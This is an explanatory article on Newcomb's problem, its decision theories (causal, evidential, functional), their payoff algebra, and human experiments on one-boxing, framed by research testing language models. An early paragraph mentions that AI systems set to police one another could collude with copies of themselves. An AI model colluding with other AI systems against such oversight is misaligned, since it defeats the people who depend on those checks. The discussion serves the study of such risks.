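# Do language models reason as causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem?

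## Newcomb's problem and what a choice reveals about causal reasoning

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and goals should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A person must choose between taking one box and taking two. A predictor has already forecast this choice and, based on the forecast, either filled one of the boxes or left it empty. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer is right. The question remains unsettled after more than fifty years of argument.

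Psychologists have posed Newcomb's problem to ordinary people since the 1970s, and researchers now pose it to language models, partly for practical reasons. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that humans rarely meet an exact copy of themselves or a reliable predictor of their behaviour, whereas other agents can duplicate an AI system or inspect its code and weights. Some AI safety proposals have several AI systems police one another, but agents that reason in certain ways about their copies could collude instead.

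Such experiments mostly record the choice of one box or two. A few lines of algebra show why this choice isn't enough to conclude that two-boxers reason about causes and one-boxers don't.

### The problem and its stipulations

In the usual version, a chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast.

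Writing A for the certain prize and B for the large one gives four possible outcomes:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | B = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | A + B = $1,001,000 | A = $1,000 |

In two of the four cells, the predictor is wrong and the chooser leaves with either both prizes or nothing. These outcomes are rare, but the case for two-boxing depends on treating them as real possibilities.

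Some experiments use versions of Newcomb's problem without boxes. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental paper, quotes a version by the philosopher James Joyce in which a psychologist offers the chooser a $1,000 bill. Last Friday, the psychologist deposited $1 million in the chooser's bank account if he expected the chooser to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected the chooser to accept it. Refusing the bill corresponds to one-boxing, and accepting it corresponds to two-boxing.

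Nozick required only that the chooser have "enormous confidence" in the predictor, as quoted in *Egan and Agents*, a paper on evidential decision theory. Later writers are stricter. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Under these conditions, the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, nobody can alter them. The chooser gets ample time to think only after that, so this thinking cannot affect the contents. The predictor is right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers. Choosers also have such good evidence for the whole set-up that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken about it. Ninan's argument, below, depends on this requirement about evidence.

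In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the contents of the opaque box are causally independent but not probabilistically independent, and the two kinds of independence are easy to confuse. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes them. Two propositions are causally independent if the truth of one has no influence on the truth of the other, and probabilistically independent if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. The choice has no influence on the contents, but anyone who learns that a chooser took only the opaque box can be nearly sure that it held the million.

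### The three theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act only by what it causes. Its best argument needs no probabilities. If the million is in the closed box, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing. Taking both is a thousand dollars better in either case, and the choice doesn't affect which case is true. Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxing would be good news. Joyce, as *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes him, concedes that a causal decision theorist may well wish she would refuse the extra thousand, since the people who refuse it are nearly all rich, but he denies that this gives her a reason to refuse it.

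Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by how good an outcome one can expect, given that one does it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer has a 99% chance of getting the million and a two-boxer has a 1% chance. The best argument for EDT is that evidentialists almost always leave the problem as millionaires and causalists almost never do. MacDermott and colleagues recall the old taunt to causalists, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality, so the wealth of one-boxers is no sign that they chose well.

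Under functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. If the predictor is accurate because it has worked through the chooser's own way of deciding, then the prediction and the choice are outputs of the same procedure, like the answers of two calculators doing the same sum. It makes little sense to deliberate as though one could change while the other stayed fixed. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing, without appealing to the choice's value as news or to backward causation.

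In formal terms the theories differ over what to hold fixed. Let D be the decision, U the payoff and D̃ the rule that produces the decision. Leaving out terms for what the chooser has observed, MacDermott and colleagues write the three quantities to maximise as:

- EDT: E[U | D = d], the expected payoff given that one does d.
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" stands for setting the decision from outside, so that it no longer carries any information about what produced it.
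- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], where one sets the rule instead of the single act.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends two-boxing because it treats the act as set from outside, independently of that rule, so changing the act doesn't change the prediction. If the rule is set instead, both the act and the prediction change.

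### The smoking lesion and the dilemma against a copy

One-boxing alone can't distinguish EDT from FDT, so philosophers use other problems alongside it.

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Smoking is pleasant and, in the usual version, harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers because more of them have the lesion. Sjölander (2026) observes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that this is a standard case of confounding. CDT recommends smoking. EDT, on the usual account, recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence that one has the lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion is not a prediction of anyone's reasoning.

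In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, two players running identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With suitable payoffs, this is Newcomb's problem. Suppose each player can keep $1,000 or give it up, and giving it up puts $1,000,000 in the other player's account. A player who gives it up ends with $1,000,000 if the copy also gives it up and nothing if the copy keeps it. A player who keeps it ends with $1,000 more in either case. These are the four cells of the table above, with the copy's move in place of the predictor's forecast.

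| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | two-boxing | smoke | defect |
| **EDT** | one-boxing | abstain (usual account) | cooperate |
| **FDT** | one-boxing | smoke | cooperate |

### What one-boxing is worth

Start with CDT. Let m be the probability the chooser gives to the million being in the closed box. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), a paper on game theory, sets out the causalist's sum in terms of conditionals such as "if I picked one box, the opaque box would have a million in it". Since the decision comes after the prediction and cannot cause it, the probability of that conditional is just m, and the same goes for the corresponding conditional about taking both. So one-boxing is worth mB, two-boxing is worth mB + A, and the advantage of one-boxing is

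mB − (mB + A) = −A.

The unknown m drops out, and the predictor's accuracy never enters the calculation. A causalist who accepts the stipulation therefore loses $1,000 by one-boxing, whether the predictor is right half the time or always.

For EDT, let p be the probability that the prediction matches the choice. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability p. Given two-boxing, it is there with probability 1 − p. One-boxing is worth pB and two-boxing is worth (1 − p)B + A, so the advantage of one-boxing is

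pB − (1 − p)B − A = (2p − 1)B − A.

One-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, p, exceeds (1 + A/B)/2. With the usual prizes of $1,000 (A) and $1,000,000 (B), the threshold is 0.5005, barely above chance. One-boxing is ahead by $199,000 at 60% accuracy and by $979,000 at 99%. Because the threshold is so low, Neal can argue that Newcomb problems don't require science fiction. A predictor could exceed it using ordinary statistical patterns, such as those linked to people's age or their grades in certain courses. Neal thinks two-boxing is plainly correct in those realistic cases.

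The formula assumes the predictor is equally good with both kinds of chooser. If it is right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, the advantage becomes (p₁ + p₂ − 1)B − A. The term in brackets is the difference between a one-boxer's chance of the million and a two-boxer's chance. A predictor can be accurate overall even when this difference is small. Suppose nine people in ten take one box and the predictor always forecasts one-boxing. It is right 90% of the time, but p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so the difference is zero and even an evidentialist should take both boxes.

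Neither formula has a special case at p = 1. Moving from 99.9% accuracy to 100% adds $2,000 to the evidentialist's advantage and nothing to the causalist's. Many people still feel that a predictor who cannot err is fundamentally different from one who errs once in a thousand cases. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* calls that view irrational and attributes it to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

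Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same number as evidential decision theory (EDT) if the predictor's accuracy comes entirely from modelling the chooser's decision procedure. If the accuracy comes from the chooser's school grades instead, changing the procedure now would not change the prediction, so FDT gives a weaker case for one-boxing.

### Ninan's argument from doubt

In "Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem", an unpublished 2006 manuscript, the Tufts University philosopher Dilip Ninan disputed the idea that one-boxing is a sign of rejecting causal decision theory (CDT). According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, he argued that anyone who actually faced the problem should give at least a small probability to the hypothesis that their choice affects the contents of the box, and that given such a probability, CDT itself recommends one-boxing.

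The sum is short. Let q be the chooser's belief in influence: the probability that the choice determines what is in the closed box, so that one-boxing puts the million there and two-boxing removes it. With probability 1 − q the stipulation holds and the box is full with probability m regardless. Then

- one-boxing is worth qB + (1 − q)mB,
- two-boxing is worth (1 − q)mB + A,

and the advantage of one-boxing is qB − A. It is positive when q exceeds A/B, which for the usual prizes is 0.001. A chooser who gives the official story 99.8% and keeps back 0.2% for the possibility of influence should take one box, on purely causal grounds. The prizes do the work here. If the doubt is mistaken it costs $1,000, and if it is right it brings in a million.

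A doubt of that size seems reasonable. The chooser would have seen a long run of predictions about free and reflective people, almost all of them correct. A trick with the boxes might explain that record, and so might some unfamiliar kind of influence. Both sound far-fetched, but one in a thousand is low enough for far-fetched possibilities, and the official story is itself rather strange. Some writers think the doubt should go much further. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) argues in *Against Newcomb* that the problem never happens and that anyone who believes they are in it should reconsider.

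Neal rules out the doubt by requiring choosers to ignore the possibility of being mistaken, which is legitimate in a thought experiment. But he also gives a reason to think the choice can influence the prediction. He argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, that the right processing is enough for experience, whatever carries it out), the simulation is itself a conscious chooser who cannot tell that it is a simulation. Someone deciding in this set-up might be the simulation, whose choice does cause the prediction, so belief in influence is not an illusion here. Neal concludes that CDT recommends one-boxing in this scenario.

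Ninan offers an explanation of why one-boxing attracts people who may be thinking only about causes and effects. The argument is not a defense of one-boxing in the problem as stated, where q is zero.

### Where the two formulas coincide

The evidentialist's advantage is (2p − 1)B − A and the doubting causalist's is qB − A. They are the same number whenever

q = 2p − 1.

One natural way to arrive at this value is to attribute all of the predictor's accuracy beyond chance to the choice's influence. If a chooser thinks that the choice settles the contents with probability q, and that otherwise the forecast is no better than a coin toss, the chooser expects the forecast to match the choice with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is (1 + q)/2. Setting this equal to the predictor's accuracy p gives q = 2p − 1. The chooser therefore gives influence a probability of 50% when the predictor is 75% accurate,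 and 98% when it is 99% accurate.

Mistaking an association for a causal effect, a very common error in statistics, gives the same value. Sjölander distinguishes the association between an act and a payoff, which compares people who did the act with people who didn't, from the causal effect, which compares what would happen if everyone did it with what would happen if no one did. The two differ when there is confounding. The share of one-boxers who have the million is exactly 2p − 1 higher than the share of two-boxers who do, and a person who reads that association as a causal effect of the same size has q = 2p − 1. If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the person gets p₁ + p₂ − 1 and still agrees with the evidentialist.

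This doesn't require an explicit theory of backward causation. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that people may have a tacit habit of treating very strong correlations as causal.

A causalist who reads accuracy as influence picks the same option as an evidentialist at every prize and every accuracy, so an experimenter cannot tell the two apart by varying the sums or the predictor. When B is $2,000, for instance, both switch to two boxes once accuracy falls below 75%. For the causalist, 75% accuracy means a q of 0.5.

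Some philosophers would say that this chooser makes no mistake. Huw Price argued in 1992 that if you believe the contents of the box depend evidentially on your choice, you must also believe that they depend on it causally, whatever the problem stipulates. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a set of notes on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book on evidential decision theory, reports the claim without endorsing it. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, writes that the two theories are incompatible whenever causal and evidential beliefs differ. If Price is right, these beliefs never differ in this way, and Newcomb's problem contains no conflict for an experiment to detect. Most writers on the subject think the stipulation makes sense, but Price's position shows that q = 2p − 1 can be a considered view as well as a mistake.

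Ninan's small doubt is different because it stays the same size whatever the predictor's record, so it can be detected in behaviour. For a causalist with q fixed at 1%, one-boxing is ahead by $9,000 at the usual prizes. If B is cut to $50,000, one-boxing is behind by $500, while an evidentialist facing a predictor with 99% accuracy still sees an advantage of $48,000. With the usual prizes but a predictor no better than chance (p = 0.5), the evidentialist switches to two boxes and the causalist still takes one.

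*Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, an online discussion thread, includes a rough version of this test. It asked readers for the lowest ratio of B to A at which they would still take one box. A causalist with a fixed doubt should name a ratio of 1/q, so one could infer the doubt from the answer. One participant reported that five people had chosen 1:1, which neither formula supports. At that ratio, one-boxing at best ties with two-boxing, and only if p or q equals 1. Perhaps those five were joking, or had settled on one-boxing as a policy regardless of the prizes.

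A chooser might also one-box without having any doubts about causation. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that one-boxers are allowing for uncertainty about decision theory itself. If a chooser gives probability r to EDT being the right theory and 1 − r to CDT, and weights the advantage of one-boxing under each theory by that theory's probability, the overall advantage is r(2p − 1)B − A. With a 99% accurate predictor, an r of just over 0.1% is enough to favor one-boxing. This calculation assumes that dollars can be added up across rival theories, which is contentious, but as an account of what a hesitant person does it is at least as plausible as belief in causal influence.

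| Chooser | Advantage of one-boxing | Takes one box at the usual prizes if |
|---|---|---|
| Causalist who accepts the stipulation | −A | never |
| Causalist with a fixed doubt q | qB − A | q > 0.001 |
| Causalist who reads accuracy as influence | (2p − 1)B − A | p > 0.5005 |
| Evidentialist | (2p − 1)B − A | p > 0.5005 |
| Undecided, with probability r for EDT | r(2p − 1)B − A | r(2p − 1) > 0.001 |

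Of these choosers, only the causal reasoner takes both boxes when the predictor is good and a million is at stake. Two-boxing under those conditions is therefore fairly good evidence of causal reasoning, provided the person has understood the rules. One-boxing gives little evidence of how the person reasons.

### How far the argument holds

Ninan's argument needs the suspected influence to run in a particular direction. Someone who thinks "my choice might affect the box somehow" must also allow for perverse influence, where taking one box empties it. If q₊ is the probability of helpful influence and q₋ that of perverse influence, the advantage of taking one box is (q₊ − q₋)B − A. If the two are equally likely, the advantage is −A, as before. The predictor's record favors helpful influence, because perverse influence would have produced a long run of failures. The argument therefore survives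 this objection, but only for choosers who take the record as evidence about causes.

The 0.1% threshold also assumes that a million dollars is a thousand times as valuable as a thousand dollars. Few people value money that way, and a different valuation would change the threshold. The equivalence with EDT, however, holds for any valuation of the four outcomes, as long as the chooser treats the forecast as a coin toss whenever the choice doesn't influence it.

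A more serious worry is that the explanation is too easy to apply. If a doubt of one in a thousand is enough, we can attribute such a doubt to any one-boxer, including convinced evidentialists. Ninan needs independent evidence that people one-box because they doubt the stipulation, and he looks for it in the smoking lesion problem.

He argues that the smoking case has the same evidential and causal structure as Newcomb's problem, yet people have different intuitions about it. Few feel inclined to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about their genes. If one-boxing came from a general taste for good news, that taste ought to show up here too. Belief in influence explains the difference. Everyone understands how a gene could cause both a craving and a disease, and nobody suspects that smoking changes the gene. The predictor's success has no such familiar explanation, so people fall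 back on the idea that their choice influences it.

One-boxing in Newcomb's problem while choosing to smoke in the smoking lesion problem is decent evidence that not all one-boxers are evidentialists. It is weaker evidence that they believe their choice influences the prediction, since functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends both choices. Someone who thinks "the predictor has modelled how I decide, and the lesion hasn't" gives the same pair of answers without any doubt about causation. Adding a prisoner's dilemma against a copy doesn't help separate these explanations, because people who follow FDT and people who tacitly believe they influence the copy will both cooperate.

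A willingness to smoke doesn't rule out EDT either. Many evidentialists argue that a person who feels the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and that smoking adds no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem blocks this defence by requiring that nothing choosers know about themselves should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy. The smoking lesion problem usually has no such requirement, so the two cases are less alike than Ninan's argument requires. Their probabilities and payoffs seldom match either. An evidentialist abstains only if the difference in cancer risk between smokers and non-smokers, multiplied by the badness of cancer, outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so one who enjoys smoking a lot will smoke if the correlation is weak enough.

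The smoking lesion problem, which researchers have also given to language models, has another drawback as a test of either people or models. Smoking does cause cancer in the real world, so a respondent who abstains may be an evidentialist, or may be a causalist who hasn't fully accepted the stipulation that smoking is harmless. Ninan gives a similar explanation for one-boxing. Answers would be easier to interpret if the problem used an invented gene and habit.

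An evidentialist and someone who believes the choice influences what is in the closed box make the same choices, so an experimenter has to ask about their causal beliefs directly. One question is whether the present choice affects what is in the closed box. A less obvious one is what a one-boxer would have received by taking both boxes. An evidentialist who has just collected the million should answer $1,001,000 and still stand by the choice. Someone who believes in the influence should answer $1,000, because the million would not have been there.

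Even these questions reveal only the beliefs that a respondent can and will state. If people have a habit of treating strong correlations as causes, it works without any explicit belief. A person with that habit may sincerely say that the choice has no effect on what is in the box, and then take one box as though it did.

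## Early surveys and experiments on people

In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky named this habit quasi-magical thinking. They used it to explain why most people in a small experiment took one box even though the predictor was an ordinary computer program. Two earlier counts had also found majorities for one-boxing, but under conditions that make people's reasons harder to infer.

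### Three counts of ordinary choosers

The first large count came from readers of *Scientific American*, who sent in their choices after Martin Gardner discussed the problem in the magazine. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 652 people had responded in 1974, and 483 of them (about 74%) took one box. They were volunteers, so they may not have been typical even of the magazine's readers. Gardner's article had also set out an argument for each option, so the votes partly reflected which argument readers found more persuasive. The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the contents of the closed box are already settled, so these readers had at least seen that claim, but their votes don't show whether they accepted it.

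MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979. Of their 19 participants, 17 took one box. The sample was tiny, and it was unclear whether participants understood that their choice did not affect the prediction. They may have supposed that it did so backward in time, which would have given them a good causal reason to take one box. By Ninan's argument, even a slight suspicion of backward causation would have given them such a reason.

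Shafir and Tversky tried to remove that suspicion in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). They told participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from an existing database. The program was fictitious but plausible, and a program working from old data gives people little reason to think that the future affects the past. Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) still took one box and 14 took both. The description does less to rule out ordinary cheating. A participant could suspect that the program registered the choice and then adjusted the payoff, in which case the choice would affect the payoff forwards in time.

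The two controlled studies suggest that one-boxing becomes less common when the predictor is less mysterious, but the samples are too small to be strong evidence. If one-boxing were equally common in both groups, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The 1992 majority is also uncertain, since forty people tossing coins would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The studies also differed in their participants and in how they worded the problem. Later research that took more care to rule out backward causation found a majority for two-boxing, which gives the suggestion some support.

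### Quasi-magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky held that once backward causation is ruled out, nobody has grounds for taking one box. They therefore wanted a psychological explanation for why most of their participants did so.

The economist Hammond (2008) quotes their definition of quasi-magical thinking in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. Magical thinking is the mistaken belief that a symbolic or indirect act can influence an outcome, for example that imagining a number helps you roll it on a die. In quasi-magical thinking, people "act as if they erroneously believe that their action influences the outcome", without really holding that belief. In the notation used earlier, a quasi-magical chooser would say that their belief in influence (q) is zero but choose as though q were above A/B.

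Gambling offers plausible examples. Henslin reported in 1967 that people throw dice harder when they want a high number, though many of them would presumably deny, if asked, that a hard throw makes one more likely. Langer found in 1975 that people value a lottery ticket more if they picked it themselves, a tendency she called the illusion of control.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone's thinking is magical or quasi-magical. As an example of magical thinking, Hammond recounts an experiment in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed hungry pigeons a little food every 15 seconds. While they waited, the birds developed odd routines, such as turning around several times, as if this brought the food. Nobody can ask a pigeon what it believes, so the turning could just as well be quasi-magical. An experimenter who records only whether a person takes one box or two can't tell the difference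 either. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* summarises Shafir and Tversky as concluding that 65% of people had "quasi-magical beliefs", but by Shafir and Tversky's definition, quasi-magical thinkers don't hold the belief they act on. The figure also assumes that every one-boxer was thinking this way.

### The prisoner's dilemma experiments

Shafir and Tversky also studied the prisoner's dilemma in the same paper, and it gave stronger evidence. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

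Telling players in a prisoner's dilemma what the other player did is like showing them what is in the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Shafir and Tversky found that 3% of players cooperated when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the other's move.

Those numbers don't fit together if players are thinking case by case. Suppose a player gives probability m to the other cooperating, and is as likely to cooperate in each case as he would be if he knew it was the true one. The overall rate of cooperation should then be

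16% × m + 3% × (1 − m),

which can't exceed 16% whatever m is. The observed rate was more than twice that. Put another way, at most 19% of players would cooperate in one or other of the informed conditions. If the groups were comparable, at least 18% would have defected on learning the other's move, whichever it was, and yet cooperated when they didn't know it.

This pattern violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If you would prefer an option whether you learned that an event had happened or that it hadn't, you should also prefer it when you don't know which is true. The causal argument for two-boxing has the same form.

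Quasi-magical thinking explains the result. While the other player's move is unknown, players can act as though their own cooperation will help to bring about the other's, but once they know the move, they can no longer hope to influence it. A taste for fairness may account for the difference between 3% and 16%, since some players seem to repay cooperation, but it doesn't explain why players cooperate more with a stranger whose move is unknown than with one who has certainly cooperated.

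Evidential decision theory (EDT) predicts the same drop. A player who expects other people to think much as she does can treat her own cooperation as a sign that the other player will cooperate too. After she learns the other's move, her own choice tells her nothing more about it, and defecting gives the better payoff. How strong must the sign be? Hammond's model of quasi-magical players, which he builds for games with many people, gives a way to work it out. Each player expects a share γC of the others to cooperate if he cooperates himself, and a smaller share γD if he defects. Apply this to the version of the dilemma in which a player either keeps a sum A or gives it up so that the other receives B. Cooperating is worth γC·B and defecting is worth γD·B + A, so cooperating looks better when

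γC − γD > A/B.

With the usual Newcomb prizes, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is enough. If the gift is worth only three times what it costs, the gap must exceed a third, which is a lot to expect of two strangers. Hammond adds that if only some players think this way and everyone knows how many, γC cannot exceed their share of the population. If that share were 37%, they would find cooperation worthwhile only when B was more than 2.7 times A.

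A companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, offers a third explanation. People may have one good reason for an option if an event happened and a different good reason if it didn't, but no clear reason when they don't know whether it happened. They are often reluctant to think through the possibilities one at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect to avoid being exploited if they know the other defected, or to get the larger prize if they know the other cooperated. When they don't know, neither motive is vivid, and mutual cooperation looks attractive. *Thinking through uncertainty* itself treats Newcomb's problem as a case of "nonconsequential" reasoning, in which people don't work through the consequences of their options.

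The experiments give good evidence that people reason differently when they don't know a fact, but they don't show that people act as if they could change it. Varying how similar the two players are would help distinguish these explanations. An evidentialist should cooperate more with someone who thinks like her, whereas similarity needn't matter to someone who merely lacks a clear reason to defect.

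### The evidentialist's reply

Only a causalist would accept Shafir and Tversky's claim that one-boxers have no grounds for their choice. For the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an evidentialist, asking whether someone prefers an act is the same as asking whether he would prefer it as a piece of news, "for he makes the news". An evidentialist can say that the money was in place before she chose, that nothing she does will move it, and that she is taking one box because people who do so nearly always find a million. She need not believe, openly or tacitly, that her choice influences what is in the box.

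Hammond equates quasi-magical thinking with following EDT. On his account, a magical thinker sees the act as a cause of the desired state, while a quasi-magical thinker sees it as evidence. If he is right, the term describes one-boxers' behaviour fairly well but also implies that it is irrational, which evidentialists deny.

A 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky is harder for evidentialists to claim. People taking a medical test chose actions that led to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although those actions obviously couldn't affect their health. This looks like the pursuit of good news for its own sake, and it counts against Ninan's use of the smoking lesion, which relied on people having little inclination to choose an act merely because it is a sign of good health. A careful evidentialist would hesitate to call this EDT, because an action chosen to produce a good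 diagnosis is no longer much of a sign of a strong heart. This is the tickle defence again, and participants who ignored it were doing something cruder than EDT recommends. Shafir and Tversky's description seems to fit this experiment better.

How an experimenter presents the problem may also make one-boxing more attractive. Hammond imagines a version in which the chooser first takes the $1,000 and may then bet it that the closed box contains $1 million. The predictor has filled the box if it foresaw the bet and left it empty otherwise, and the chooser keeps the contents whether or not she bets. The four possible outcomes are the same as in the original problem, yet Hammond finds the bet quite tempting at odds of 1,000 to 1. A causalist can answer that placing this bet, unlike an ordinary one, doesn't cause the payout. The language of betting could lead participants to assume, without noticing,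 a causal connection that the problem rules out.

### Predicting choices from mouse movements

In the three early counts, the predictions were hypothetical. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports an attempt to predict participants' actual choices. The researchers recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while reading the explanation of the task and while deciding. From these movements, they predicted decisions in advance with 73% accuracy. The consistency of the movements before and during the decision was also related to reaction time, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that participants were undecided between the two options.

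If a predictor were right 73% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT would favour one-boxing by $459,000 at the usual prizes. But someone who always predicted one-boxing would have been right about 74% of Gardner's readers without any mouse data, so 73% accuracy is impressive only to the extent that it beats this kind of guess.

The prediction in this experiment has a familiar explanation. A participant's early leaning can affect both their hand movement and their later choice, just as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem affects both smoking and cancer. Ninan's account implies that people told about this mechanism should be less tempted to think that their choice influences the prediction, and so should take both boxes more often. An evidentialist would care only about how accurate the prediction was.

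### Philosophers and forum users

Unlike the early participants, philosophers lean towards two-boxing. In a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% towards two-boxing, with the rest undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or holding some other view. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives figures from the earlier PhilPapers survey and from a 2012 survey of LessWrong, a forum whose users have a strong interest in decision theory.

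| Group | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates (217) | 18.4% | 16.1% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty (931) | 21.3% | 31.4% | 40% |
| Specialists in decision theory (31) | 25.8% | 61.3% | 30% |
| Philosophers, 2020 survey | about 31% | about 40% | about 44% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 (1,183) | 61.4% | 6.6% | 90% |

Superstition seems to explain little of the one-boxing in these figures. In the earlier survey, most theists with an opinion took one box and most atheists took two, but the correlation between atheism and two-boxing was only 0.125, so each accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The LessWrong results are stronger evidence against that explanation, since one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by nine to one on a forum where atheism and a physicalist view of the mind were popular. In a separate poll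 on the forum, 77% of respondents said they were at least 80% sure of one-boxing. Many of these people had read arguments for one-boxing that don't rely on backward causation.

That reading may also explain their agreement. Nearly all LessWrong posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and several commenters credited the influence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the forum. One commenter noted that the original wording of the problem explicitly ruled out reverse causation, and contrasted it with Yudkowsky's version. Academic philosophers' views are no more independent of one another. Specialists may favour two boxes because they understand the problem better, because of what their teachers thought, or because people who already accept causal decision theory (CDT) are more likely to enter the field.

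Slovic and Tversky proposed in 1974 that the better people understand a sound principle of reasoning, the more they tend to follow it. This idea might help to decide whether expertise should count. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, applied it to several reasoning tasks. They asked whether more reflective and more able people gave the standard answers more often, and showed participants arguments for and against those answers. On two disputed probability puzzles, the arguments did not shift participants strongly towards the standard answer.

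In surveys on Newcomb's problem, greater familiarity with the arguments is associated with two-boxing among academic philosophers but with one-boxing on LessWrong. Three-quarters of Gardner's readers chose one box after seeing a case for each side, but nobody had recorded which choice they favored beforehand.

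## Two studies in which the majority switched to two boxes

In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Preston Greene, Andrew J. Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen gave Newcomb's problem to people who, unlike Gardner's readers, saw no arguments for either choice. The researchers checked that participants understood the payoffs, and expected most of them to take one box. In study 1, 84 of 99 participants (85%) did. In study 2, which used almost the same text, only 31 of 92 (34%) did.

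The philosophy journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2024. A correction to the article (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) changed only the form of Latham's name and his affiliation.

The gap of 51 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. With samples of this size, the true gap is very likely between 39 and 63 points. Greene and his co-authors think that two extra quiz questions explain most of it, and that people take one box mainly because they tacitly assume that their choice determines where the money is. The questions probably did matter, but it is much harder to show from these data that they worked by changing what people assumed about causes.

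### The game show

Both studies used a version of Joyce's story without boxes. In it, a game show host offers the participant $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether the participant would take the money or refuse it. The show put $1 million into the participant's bank account if the machine predicted a refusal, and nothing otherwise. The participant may not check the account before the show starts. The machine has made 2 million predictions, all of them correct. Refusing the $1,000 is one-boxing, and taking it is two-boxing.

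Participants read the order of events, but not that their choice couldn't change what was in the account. They had to infer this causal independence from the fact that any transfer had already happened. The comprehension questions didn't test that inference, since they covered only how much money a contestant would get in a given case.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
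| Payment for taking part | $1 | $1.50 |
| Sentence on how the machine gets its information | no | yes |
| Comprehension questions about the game show | 2 | 4 |
| Recruits | 343 | 320 |
| Excluded | 244 (71%) | 228 (71%) |
| One-boxing | 84 (85%) | 31 (34%) |
| Two-boxing | 15 (15%) | 61 (66%) |

Greene and colleagues list three differences between the studies. One is that participants in study 2 read that the machine "collects information about you prior to arriving on the gameshow" and bases its prediction on that. Study 1 didn't explain the machine's success, so participants could suppose that it received information from the future.

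The comprehension questions also changed. Study 1 had two, both about cases in which the machine predicted correctly. A contestant who refuses the money after a predicted refusal gets $1 million, and one who takes it after the machine predicted that gets $1,000. For study 2, the researchers added questions about wrong predictions. A contestant who refuses after the machine predicted taking the money gets nothing, and one who takes it after a predicted refusal gets $1,001,000.

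Participants in study 1 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and those in study 2 came from Prolific, another online recruitment platform.

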